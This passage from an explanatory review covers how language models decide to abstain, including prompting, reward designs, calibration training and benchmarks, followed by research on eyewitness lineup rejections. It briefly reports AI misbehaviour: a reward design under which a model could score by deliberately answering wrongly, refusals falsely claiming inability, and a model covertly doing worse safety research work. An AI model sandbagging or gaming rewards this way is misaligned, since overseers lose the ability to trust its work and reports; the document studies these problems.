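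Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test. But when they had to apply the rule to their own answers instead of to a given number, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

Moon suggests a way to reconcile these results with I-CALM, where the reward for abstaining mattered a great deal. A model may respond to whether abstaining is rewarded at all, and much less to the size of the reward.

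Leading commercial models do better, though not well. The four in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, but still too seldom. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models also adjusted in the right direction, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when it needed to be only 10% sure to answer. Moon also cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which models abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty changed. People in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments adjusted much more clearly when a single error could cost them all their winnings, although they were playing for real money, while the models were only reading about points.

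One alternative is to take the decision away from the model. Moon made each model answer every question, measured its confidence in a fresh chat, and used questions with known answers to convert that confidence into a more realistic chance of being right. Only answers above the threshold were kept. The table compares this with the models' own decisions when they had the "I abstain" line:

| Threshold | Model decides: answered | Model decides: right | Outside rule: answered | Outside rule: right |
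|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The models' own decisions about whether to answer were about equally strict at every threshold. The outside rule allowed many more answers when the threshold was low and fewer when it was high. It earned clearly more points at 50%, but the difference at 75% could be due to chance. At 90%, neither method scored much better than never answering.

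The outside rule also needs to be set up with questions that resemble the real ones. When Moon set it up with general trivia and applied it to PopQA's more obscure facts, it was too lenient. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than a model that abstained on all of them.

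## Whether training can tie abstention to knowledge

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only draw on behavior the model learned in earlier training. Further training can change that behavior, but it may make the model abstain more often without improving its choices about when to do so.

### Labeling what a model doesn't know

In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, researchers ask a model each training question, then train it to express doubt on the ones it gets wrong. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They collected 256 responses to each question and changed the reference answer to "I don't know" only if every response was wrong.

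Such labels describe the model before training, so they go out of date as it learns. The model can also learn to use the phrase without learning when it applies. One model solved 83% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, before R-Tuning on factual questions. Afterward, it solved only 2% and declined 91%.

### A reward with three values

Reinforcement learning does not need a list of failures, because the model attempts each question during training and the reward depends on the result. Wei and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring for benchmarks gives the same values when the confidence target is 50%, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds one half.

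The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Responses with positive results become more probable, and those with negative results become less probable. Suppose that two responses in a group of eight are right, five are wrong and one is an abstention. The average reward is −0.375, so the abstention is better than average and becomes more probable. With five right and two wrong, the average is +0.375 and the abstention becomes less probable. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it currently gets wrong more often than right.

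The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions that came with retrieved documents. The two-way reward gives an abstention the same score as an error.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
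| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward lowered accuracy by about 4 points and halved the errors. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, the model with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time. It still solved 85% of the GSM8K problems, so it had not started abstaining on questions it could answer.

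Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which move the break-even point to 25% and 75%. Abstention rose from 15% at the lowest reward to 34% at the highest. They concluded that a reward of 0 works best, but they scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives an abstention 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with that reward would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much an error matters to the user.

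### Paying for honest confidence

A model trained this way either answers or abstains, so its answers don't show how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to reason about the question, give an answer, consider what could be wrong with it, and state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty, which is the squared gap between *q* and that 1 or 0. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

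If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

The part in brackets is the expected Brier score, which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Substituting this gives

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. The model therefore earns the most, *p*² on average, by stating its confidence honestly. At *p* = 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

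The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because the Brier penalty alone would give a perfect score to wrong answers stated with 0% confidence. If the penalty counts double, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so on hard questions the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

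Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with different rewards. With the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. The double penalty lowered accuracy on questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the relevant passages. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The same penalty reduced accuracy to zero on one set of math problems and had no effect on another. Some of the model's responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

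A reward can also create the right incentives and still train a model badly. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards, which leans toward underconfidence, provably favors both honesty and effort. Yet on the easier problems in one math set, the model trained with it got 33% right, while the model rewarded only for correctness got 53%. The proofs show which behavior earns the most reward, but they don't guarantee that training will produce it.

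Damani and colleagues' own reward worked well on questions like those in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant ones, and then also tested it on six other sets of questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve | Calibration error, other questions | Area under the ROC curve, other questions |
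|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier penalty made that confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model trained only for correctness already had a comparable signal in the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. That signal had an area under the curve of 0.72 on the type of question used in training and 0.60 on other types. So on familiar questions, the new reward seems mainly to have trained the model to state a signal it already had.

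Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. The instruction reduced the calibration error of the model trained only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the instruction. On unfamiliar questions, however, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

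### One model for many targets

Either an outside rule or the model itself still has to turn a stated confidence into a decision to answer or abstain. The model can do this using a confidence target in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, published in October 2026, describes RLEC, a method for training one model to follow any target. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried training a model with Kalai's penalty, *t*/(1 − *t*), and a random target *t* for each question, but their model abstained about equally often whatever the target was.

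The RLEC paper attributes the problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight responses has four abstentions, which score 0, and four errors. At a target of 50%, an error costs 1 point, so the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. After normalization, each abstention gets +1 and each error gets −1. At a target of 90%, an error costs 9 points, so the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, but the normalized rewards are still +1 and −1. The size of the penalty affects the normalized rewards only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

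RLEC therefore subtracts the average but doesn't divide. In the same example, each error now counts nine times as much at the 90% target as at the 50% target. Questions with high targets can then dominate the training and make it unstable. To counter this, RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a question by a factor that shrinks as the target rises, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. The factor is phased in, so that the model first learns to tell the targets apart and then trains more stably.

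When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. The share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%, which was still short of the 90% target.

The averages also combine very different results across subject areas. A 30-billion-parameter version met every target on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. On two tests of factual recall, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 21 and 37 percentage points, respectively. When it had to answer every question, it got only 20% and 8% right. On both tests, it would have scored higher by always abstaining. RLEC trained the model on math problems and questions with supporting paragraphs, which may have taught it little about judging its own memory for facts.

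### Always abstaining and never abstaining

Training with a reward for abstention can also collapse. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small neural network in a maze. The network can try to reach a goal, worth 1 point, or retreat to a nearby safe square, worth less. It earns nothing if it hits a wall or runs out of time. When the safe square was worth 0.3 points or more, the network soon always retreated. At 0.1, it almost never retreated. It kept some ability to reach the goal only at 0.2, and its progress soon stopped.

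The model gets stuck abstaining because the algorithm learns only by comparing responses with different rewards. If a model abstains 99.9% of the time, about 99% of groups of eight responses will consist entirely of abstentions. All eight rewards are then equal, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) adds that the usual safeguard, a term that pulls the model back toward its starting point, can also weaken as the model nears constant abstention.

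The opposite failure has a similar cause. If a model never outputs "I don't know" during training, training can't reinforce abstention, even where it would have earned a higher reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that the confidence target then has no effect either. Under the paper's reward, raising the target lowers the reward for every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change.

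Arora and colleagues' remedy is to maximize a sum of logarithms instead of the average reward:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

Here *c* is the value of abstaining. As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to attempt the task never goes away. On problems from AIME, a difficult math competition, the most cautious model was wrong 8.9% of the time, versus 79.1% for a model trained only to succeed, and its solve rate was just 3.1 percentage points lower.

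This is a large reduction in errors, but the cautious model was less reliable than its training reward might suggest. The comparison model can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems, so at most about two-thirds of the cautious model's answers were right. With *c* set at 0.8, a plain reward would favor answering only when the chance of being right is above 80%. Because this objective uses logarithms, it also favors some attempts with a lower chance of success. If a model's attempts at a problem succeed 20% of the time, the objective is highest when the model still attempts the problem a quarter of the time.

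A less extreme failure is to decline questions that the model could have answered. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled more responses from a small Llama model on questions to which it had replied "I don't know". When the model answered, it was usually wrong, but on some of the questions it was right more than half the time, and on a few almost always. They therefore made the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. In a group with three answers, an abstention earns about 0.44 points if all three are wrong and loses the same amount if all three are right.

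### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Many recent models have learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, usually with rewards for correct answers to math and programming problems. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how this training affects abstention. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer as asked, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight.

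The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained appropriately 24% less often on average, and they did worse even on math, the subject of much of their training. They often invented the missing information. With more room to reason, one of them solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

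The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had an internal signal of whether a problem was solvable but failed to act on it. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, monitoring worked better than control. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is the training rewards, which favor definite answers. Results from the open Tulu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each training stage, fit this explanation. The early stages mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made it worse.

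*AbstentionBench* tested models that are now old, but newer work has found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions and again found that reasoning training had weakened abstention, although the models detected early on that information was missing. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of planning for robots, higher reasoning effort made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models less likely to decline impossible or unclear instructions. The six models in its main comparison declined 41% of instructions that referred to a missing object, but under 3% of those that could refer to more than one object.

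These benchmarks measure only part of honest abstention. Nobody can answer a question that leaves out necessary information, but a question about a stranger's birthday has a right answer that the model may not know. A model could learn to detect incomplete questions without learning to detect gaps in its own knowledge.

### Trained abstention against a simple threshold

A model that has learned to abstain should be compared with a much simpler system, in which the model answers every question and an outside rule discards the low-confidence answers. The comparison is fair only if both systems answer the same share of questions, since either could reduce its errors just by answering fewer.

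A lower error rate doesn't prove better abstention, even at equal coverage. In the earlier example, the model had wrong answers to 40 of 100 questions. It abstained on 50 questions, which withheld 35 of the wrong answers and left 5 errors. If training corrects three of those errors and the model still withholds 35 wrong answers, it makes 2 errors, but its choices about when to abstain are no better.

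Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects for three small open models on three sets of factual questions. They compared training with Wei and colleagues' three-way reward against setting thresholds on the untrained models' confidence. When the threshold used the probability of the words in the answer, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. The figure was 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, and 84.3% for the models trained to abstain. The trained models therefore chose when to abstain about as well as a good threshold did, and their remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

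The next step was to train a model only for accuracy and then add a threshold for abstaining. The table shows the average error rate among the questions answered, with coverage matched within each row. UCPO, a 2026 method, adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The last column uses a probe, a small program that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity.

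| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Untrained model, semantic entropy threshold | Accuracy-trained model, probe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| Three-way reward | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on a model with no extra training. The three-way reward did much better than either. Compared with three versions of that reward, accuracy training plus a probe had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. Nearly all of that advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B. The three-way reward was very slightly better on the other two models, so the overall result is best read as a tie.

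A developer can move the threshold at any time, which is a practical advantage. When Zhang and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 and retrained their models, coverage usually changed by less than 5 percentage points. The same change more than doubled abstention in Wei and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because only Wei and colleagues' questions came with retrieved documents.

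A good threshold has drawbacks too. Semantic entropy requires several answers to each question, and a probe requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give their customers. Accuracy training can also weaken the signals a threshold relies on. In one of the three models, it made the model's own confidence signals much less informative, and only the probe, which the researchers retrained afterward, held up well.

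Terven and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B and confidence targets of 65% and 85%. For a simple filter, they asked the model whether its answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability to make it more realistic. They also trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 examples marked right or wrong. The filter released answers to 20.2% of trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained judge released answers to 30.9%, and only 14.5% of those were wrong. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the filter. Training can therefore improve discriminability as well as caution, at least when it teaches a model to judge answers.

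Models that Terven and colleagues trained to abstain by reinforcement learning did no better than the simple filter. The best of four variants answered 27.6% of the trivia questions and got 22.1% of those wrong. This is weak evidence against the approach, because each training run used only 504 questions and the results varied widely between runs.

The judge's success did not carry over to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. There, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, when even the lower target allowed only 35%. Always abstaining would have scored higher. Some answers marked wrong were right but worded unexpectedly, but correcting the ones a reviewer found did not bring the judge's score above zero.

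Training models to abstain may work better in mathematics. Arora and colleagues' models solved more problems with fewer errors than models using Damani and colleagues' stated confidence with a threshold. The steps of a proof can show that an attempt is stuck, while recalling a date involves no such intermediate steps to check. But unlike Zhang and colleagues, Arora and colleagues did not separate better abstention from better problem-solving. In the RLEC experiments, which included both math and factual questions, training a model to abstain and applying the same kind of threshold led to about the same number of errors at equal coverage.

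So far, models trained to abstain have not clearly chosen better when to do so than models trained to answer well and given a good confidence threshold. Both approaches depend on a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and that signal is still poor on unfamiliar factual questions.

### Where released models stand

Commercial models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, it reports the share that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

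These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they don't show how often a user will see an error. A model that guesses on half of the questions it can't answer will be wrong on 35% of all questions if it gets 30% of them right, but on only 15% if it gets 70% right. Models with almost the same accuracy can also have very different guess rates. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, o4-mini had a guess rate of 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini had one of 33%.

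A low rate doesn't prove good discriminability either, since a model that always abstained would score 0%. The gap between 4% and 59% probably reflects very different criteria for answering, but the rates can't show how many right answers Gemini 4 Argon withheld, or whether longer reasoning led the other two models to guess more. Both ran at maximum effort, which lowered abstention in the robot-planning test, but testing for the same effect here would require their results at lower effort.

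## What a non-answer or a hedge tells the listener

Artificial Analysis counts all abstentions alike in the guess rates it publishes, whatever the model writes in place of an answer. But people can learn something from a non-answer. When a witness picks nobody from a lineup, the police have some reason to doubt that their suspect is guilty. Similarly, a chatbot's user has a better idea of what to do next if the chatbot explains why it can't answer.

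### Evidence of innocence

Witnesses pick a filler in an estimated 24% of lineups and reject another 35%, according to Iowa State University's *Better Eyewitness Lineup Improves Accuracy, Detecting Innocence*. Both responses count in the suspect's favor. *Too good to be true* (2016) points out that if the suspect is innocent, a witness who wrongly picks a filler has also correctly passed over the suspect.

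The strength of this evidence depends on how often witnesses respond the same way when the suspect is guilty. *The Reveal Procedure* (Yilmaz, Lebensfeld and Wilson, 2022) gives the necessary figures for 693 people who watched a man paint graffiti on a classroom wall and then viewed an ordinary six-photo lineup. The last column assumes that half the suspects are guilty, and the 4.5% is the usual estimate of one pick in six.

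| Response | Culprit present | Culprit absent | Chance that the suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | 75% | 4.5% | 94% |
| Picks a filler | 7% | 22.5% | 24% |
| Rejects the lineup | 19% | 73% | 21% |

Picking the suspect multiplies the odds of guilt by about 17, while rejecting the lineup divides them by only about 4. The video showed the culprit's face in close-up for about eight seconds. Rejections are probably even weaker evidence when witnesses had a worse view, because witnesses who remember the culprit badly will often reject a lineup that includes him.

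When a witness answers "I don't know" to a lineup, that should usually be evidence that the culprit isn't in it. A witness who sees the culprit may recognize him and so have no need to abstain, which can't happen if everyone in the lineup is innocent. This evidence will be weak if most abstentions come from people who barely saw the crime, since they would abstain about equally often whether or not the culprit was there.

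### Why confidence in a rejection is less informative

A witness who picks someone from a lineup is judging how well one face matches her memory. Rejecting the lineup is a claim about all the faces, so a witness's confidence in a rejection may reflect the whole set instead of the suspect's face.

A witness's confidence in rejecting a lineup can be a poor guide to whether the rejection is correct. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) compared a lineup containing the culprit with three that replaced him with lookalikes like those a face-recognition search returns. People who picked someone were more confident when the culprit was there. People who rejected the lineup were about equally confident in all four conditions, even though rejecting it was wrong when the culprit was there.

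Yilmaz and her coauthors used signal detection theory to show how this could happen. In their simulation, fillers match the witness's memory with an average strength of 0 and culprits with an average of 1.5. The witness picks the best match if its strength exceeds 1.5. Otherwise she rejects the lineup, with confidence based on the average strength of all six faces. Suppose the culprit scores 1.4, just short of the criterion, and the five fillers score −0.9 each. The average is (1.4 − 4.5) ÷ 6, or about −0.52, low enough in the simulation for a highly confident rejection. She is confident because the fillers match so poorly, even though she nearly picked the culprit. If an officer had asked about him alone, she would have had little confidence in his innocence.

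Across 100,000 simulated lineups, 76% of highly confident rejections were correct when confidence depended on an average over all the faces, and 89% were correct when it depended only on the suspect's face. The researchers chose settings that reproduced the weak link between confidence and accuracy for rejections, so the simulation shows that averaging could explain that weak link, but not that witnesses do average. They might instead judge by the two best matches, for example.

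### Asking about the suspect

The simulation suggests a simple fix, which Yilmaz and colleagues call the reveal procedure. After a witness rejects the lineup, the screen highlights the suspect, and she rates how sure she is that this person is not the culprit, but she can't change her decision. The researchers tested it in three experiments with 3,346 people in total.

In the first experiment, 94% of rejections made with at least 90% confidence were correct with the reveal procedure, compared with 83% in an ordinary lineup. However, for unexplained reasons, people in the reveal group had rejected more of the target-absent lineups even before the procedures differed. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, and this early difference disappeared while the improvement remained (93% against 83%). In a third experiment, with nine photos, the difference was only 89% to 87% and could be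 due to chance. In all three experiments, more innocent suspects received a highly confident rejection with the reveal procedure, with no significant increase for guilty ones.

*Improving the diagnostic value of lineup rejections* (Seale-Carlisle, 2024) found that confidence was already fairly informative about rejections in ordinary lineups, more so than the researchers had expected and unlike in some earlier work. The link between confidence and accuracy was still significantly stronger with the reveal procedure, whether witnesses expressed their confidence in words or numbers.

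The procedure has a practical drawback because it shows the witness, and any officer who can see the screen, which person is the suspect. An officer who didn't already know could then influence the confidence statement, and the witness would recognize the suspect at any later test. A computer could keep the suspect's identity from the officer, but not from the witness.

Andrew Smith and Nydia Ayala at Iowa State avoid this problem by asking about every photo. In their rule-out procedure, the witness first responds to the lineup as usual and then states how confident she is that each person she did not pick is not the culprit. This also recovers information from witnesses who pick fillers. A witness might pick the second man with 60% confidence but be certain that the fourth, who is the suspect, is innocent, and an ordinary lineup would not record that certainty.

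In a test of the rule-out procedure, 3,281 people watched a video of a simulated crime that showed the culprit's face for 45 seconds. In ordinary lineups without the culprit, 11% of participants rejected the lineup with complete confidence. With the rule-out procedure, 43% were completely confident that the innocent suspect was not the culprit. The accuracy of these completely confident judgments rose from 81% to 87%.

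These figures also imply a drawback that Iowa State University does not mention. If half the lineups contained the culprit, the share of guilty suspects whom witnesses ruled out with complete confidence rose from about 3% to about 6%. That increase is worth accepting to have 32 more innocent suspects in every 100 ruled out the same way, but a witness's complete certainty that "it is not that guy" still can't clear a suspect by itself.

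### Four kinds of non-answer from a model

A chatbot can fail to answer for reasons that have little in common, and each calls for a different response from the user:

| Reply | Claim | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | An answer exists, but the model doesn't have it | Look elsewhere |
| "Nobody could know" | The answer is unknown, or the question leaves out something essential | Add the missing information, or stop looking |
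| "The question is mistaken" | The question assumes something false | Check the assumption |
| "I would rather not" | The model won't answer, whether or not it could | Ask for something else, or ask someone else |

When a model replies "I don't know," it describes its own ignorance. "The question is mistaken" is instead a claim about the question, and it can be false, as a witness can be wrong in saying that the culprit isn't in a lineup. A refusal doesn't indicate whether the model knows the answer.

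Evaluations separate these messages only partly. *AbstentionBench* excludes refusals based on safety, policy or copyright, and sorts its questions by what is wrong with them: no known answer, a false premise, dependence on personal opinion, events after the model's training, missing facts or an unclear purpose. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested handled questions with no known answer well but struggled with the other kinds.

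The benchmark sorts the questions this way, but its scoring doesn't check whether the model's reply fits the problem. It counts any response that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including one that merely expresses uncertainty. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* gives its automatic judge the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A model passes if it points out that leopards have no wings, but it also passes if it replies "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that", which doesn't tell the user what is wrong with the question.

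Other evaluators distinguish hedges from abstentions differently. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks models physics questions about videos, counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, while a judge following the broader definition might call it an abstention. *TRAPSBench* also counts "neither" as an abstention when the question offers two options, which is like recording a lineup rejection as "I don't know". So abstention rates from different benchmarks can't be compared directly.

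Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their models learned in training to give the same "I don't know" when a question has no answer and when a math problem is too hard for them. A user who gets that reply can't tell whether a better model could answer.

### Blaming the question

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell these two cases apart. The researchers gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to answer, to report that the question was unclear or incomplete, or to report that the answer was beyond them. They used each model's own responses to determine which questions were too hard for it, rather than deciding in advance. If a question had an answer and the model got it wrong or declined to give one, the correct report for that model was "beyond me".

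They scored each kind of report from 0 to 100 with the F1 measure, which is high only if a model catches most of the relevant cases and rarely uses the label wrongly. On questions that required factual knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for recognizing flawed questions but 29 for recognizing its own limits. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored 70 and 4, respectively.

Models made errors in both directions about whether the difficulty lay in the question or in the model. One problem gives the amount of chocolate Marissa makes compared with Ruiz, but not how much Ruiz makes. Models often introduced algebraic symbols for the missing amounts and then attributed the failure to their own inability to work them out. Another question asks which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that lacked it often labeled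 the question vague.

Longer reasoning often made models worse at recognizing their limits. On math problems, the largest Qwen3 model scored 85 on this measure without extended reasoning and 0 with it, although its accuracy hardly changed. But GPT-5 mini, which also reasons at length, scored 90 on the same problems. The researchers suspect that reasoning training teaches models to treat every problem as solvable, so that when they fail, they attribute the failure to the problem. A low score can also mean that the model simply gave wrong answers.

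Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, measured more directly how well models identify the source of their difficulty. Models had to choose among three explanations: the question was ambiguous, the supplied documents were inadequate, or the problem was too hard for the model. The best model chose correctly in 55% of cases, while always choosing ambiguity would have been correct in 38%. Llama 3 70B came close to always choosing ambiguity. It recognized 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 2% of the problems beyond its ability. GPT-4o was less extreme, recognizing 76% and 20% respectively.

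In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, and a search returns documents about London. The model should search again, but it may instead ask whether the user means London. That question makes the user responsible for a bad search, even though it looks modest.

These models are one or two generations old, and newer ones may do better. Models can also have the opposite fault. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognize ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost always answered them in ordinary use.

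Asking a model why it is uncertain seems to reduce abstention little, if at all. When Ren and his coauthors asked two models to name the source of their uncertainty, the models abstained about as often as when they could reply only with "I don't know". *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested models on images obscured by fog or murky water and found that some even abstained much more often when the option named the reason than when it was a plain "I don't know".

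Training can also improve the distinction. Ren and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary math problems, problems they had made extremely hard, and problems with missing information. A correct answer or a correct label earned 1 point, calling an ordinary problem too hard earned 0, and other errors lost 1 point. The model's score for recognizing its own limits rose from 23 to 54 on reasoning questions and from 8 to 21 on factual ones, without loss of accuracy. When they trained the same model only on answerable problems, its score for recognizing flaws in reasoning questions fell from 69 to 21.

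### Declared and undeclared refusals

Refusals also differ in the reasons given. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason the model gave. A model may claim that it can't do what was asked, that its rules forbid it, or that the request is wrong, or it may give no reason. Most models mainly gave ethical reasons.

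Honest abstention requires distinguishing "I can't" from "I won't," because "I can't" is false if the model could comply. A user who believes it may conclude that the task is impossible, or that a more capable model would help. Li and colleagues are more concerned that moral criticism can make users feel ashamed, especially on sensitive subjects. A developer who softens a refusal for that reason should avoid replacing an awkward but true explanation with a polite, false claim that the model can't comply.

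A refusal is least honest when the model doesn't disclose it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### Confidence in a witness's own words

Unlike most laboratory participants, real witnesses usually express their confidence in words. According to Penn Today, police officers then decide whether a witness was confident, and that judgment can introduce error. Jennifer Thompson's confidence, for example, is hard to judge because she said both "I think this is the guy" and "Yeah. This is the one" during the same identification.

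*Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing* describes a language model trained to classify adult witnesses' statements as high, medium or low confidence, using only their words. It chose the right level for 71% of 4,541 witnesses, and its ratings predicted accuracy about as well as the witnesses' own numerical ratings did. A court could therefore get useful information from an old police file that records only what the witness said. But the model's rating can't replace the exact words, because it was wrong for the other 29%.

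The model also measures how vague a statement is, which the researchers call "confidence entropy". Entropy is high when a statement is about equally likely to express any of several levels of confidence, such as medium or high. This vagueness gave independent information about whether the witness was right, which a single number would omit.

In *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022) found that a witness's wording helped to predict accuracy even after they accounted for her numerical confidence and response speed. The wording was more informative from people who were good at recognizing faces. In his 2024 study, Seale-Carlisle found that wording had the same advantage when witnesses rejected a lineup. Weber and Perfect saw the vagueness of phrases like "moderately sure" as a reason to prefer a plain "don't know". The findings on wording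 suggest that this vagueness is partly useful, and that officers should write down the witness's exact words as well as a number.

### How listeners misjudge witnesses

People are not as good at using these words. In experiments by Chad Dodson and David Dobolyi, volunteers played police officers and translated witnesses' statements into percentages. When a witness added "I remember his eyes", they rated her as less confident than when she expressed the same confidence without a reason. The drop was largest for witnesses who were very sure. Adding "He is very familiar" did not lower the ratings in this way.

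A witness who gives a reason that others can check, such as the suspect's eyes, may seem less sure than one who doesn't. *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* (Lebensfeld, 2022) reviews the likely explanation, which is that a listener can look at the suspect's eyes and decide they are ordinary, but can't check a feeling of familiarity. Later research supports this, because the effect mostly disappeared when the feature really was distinctive.

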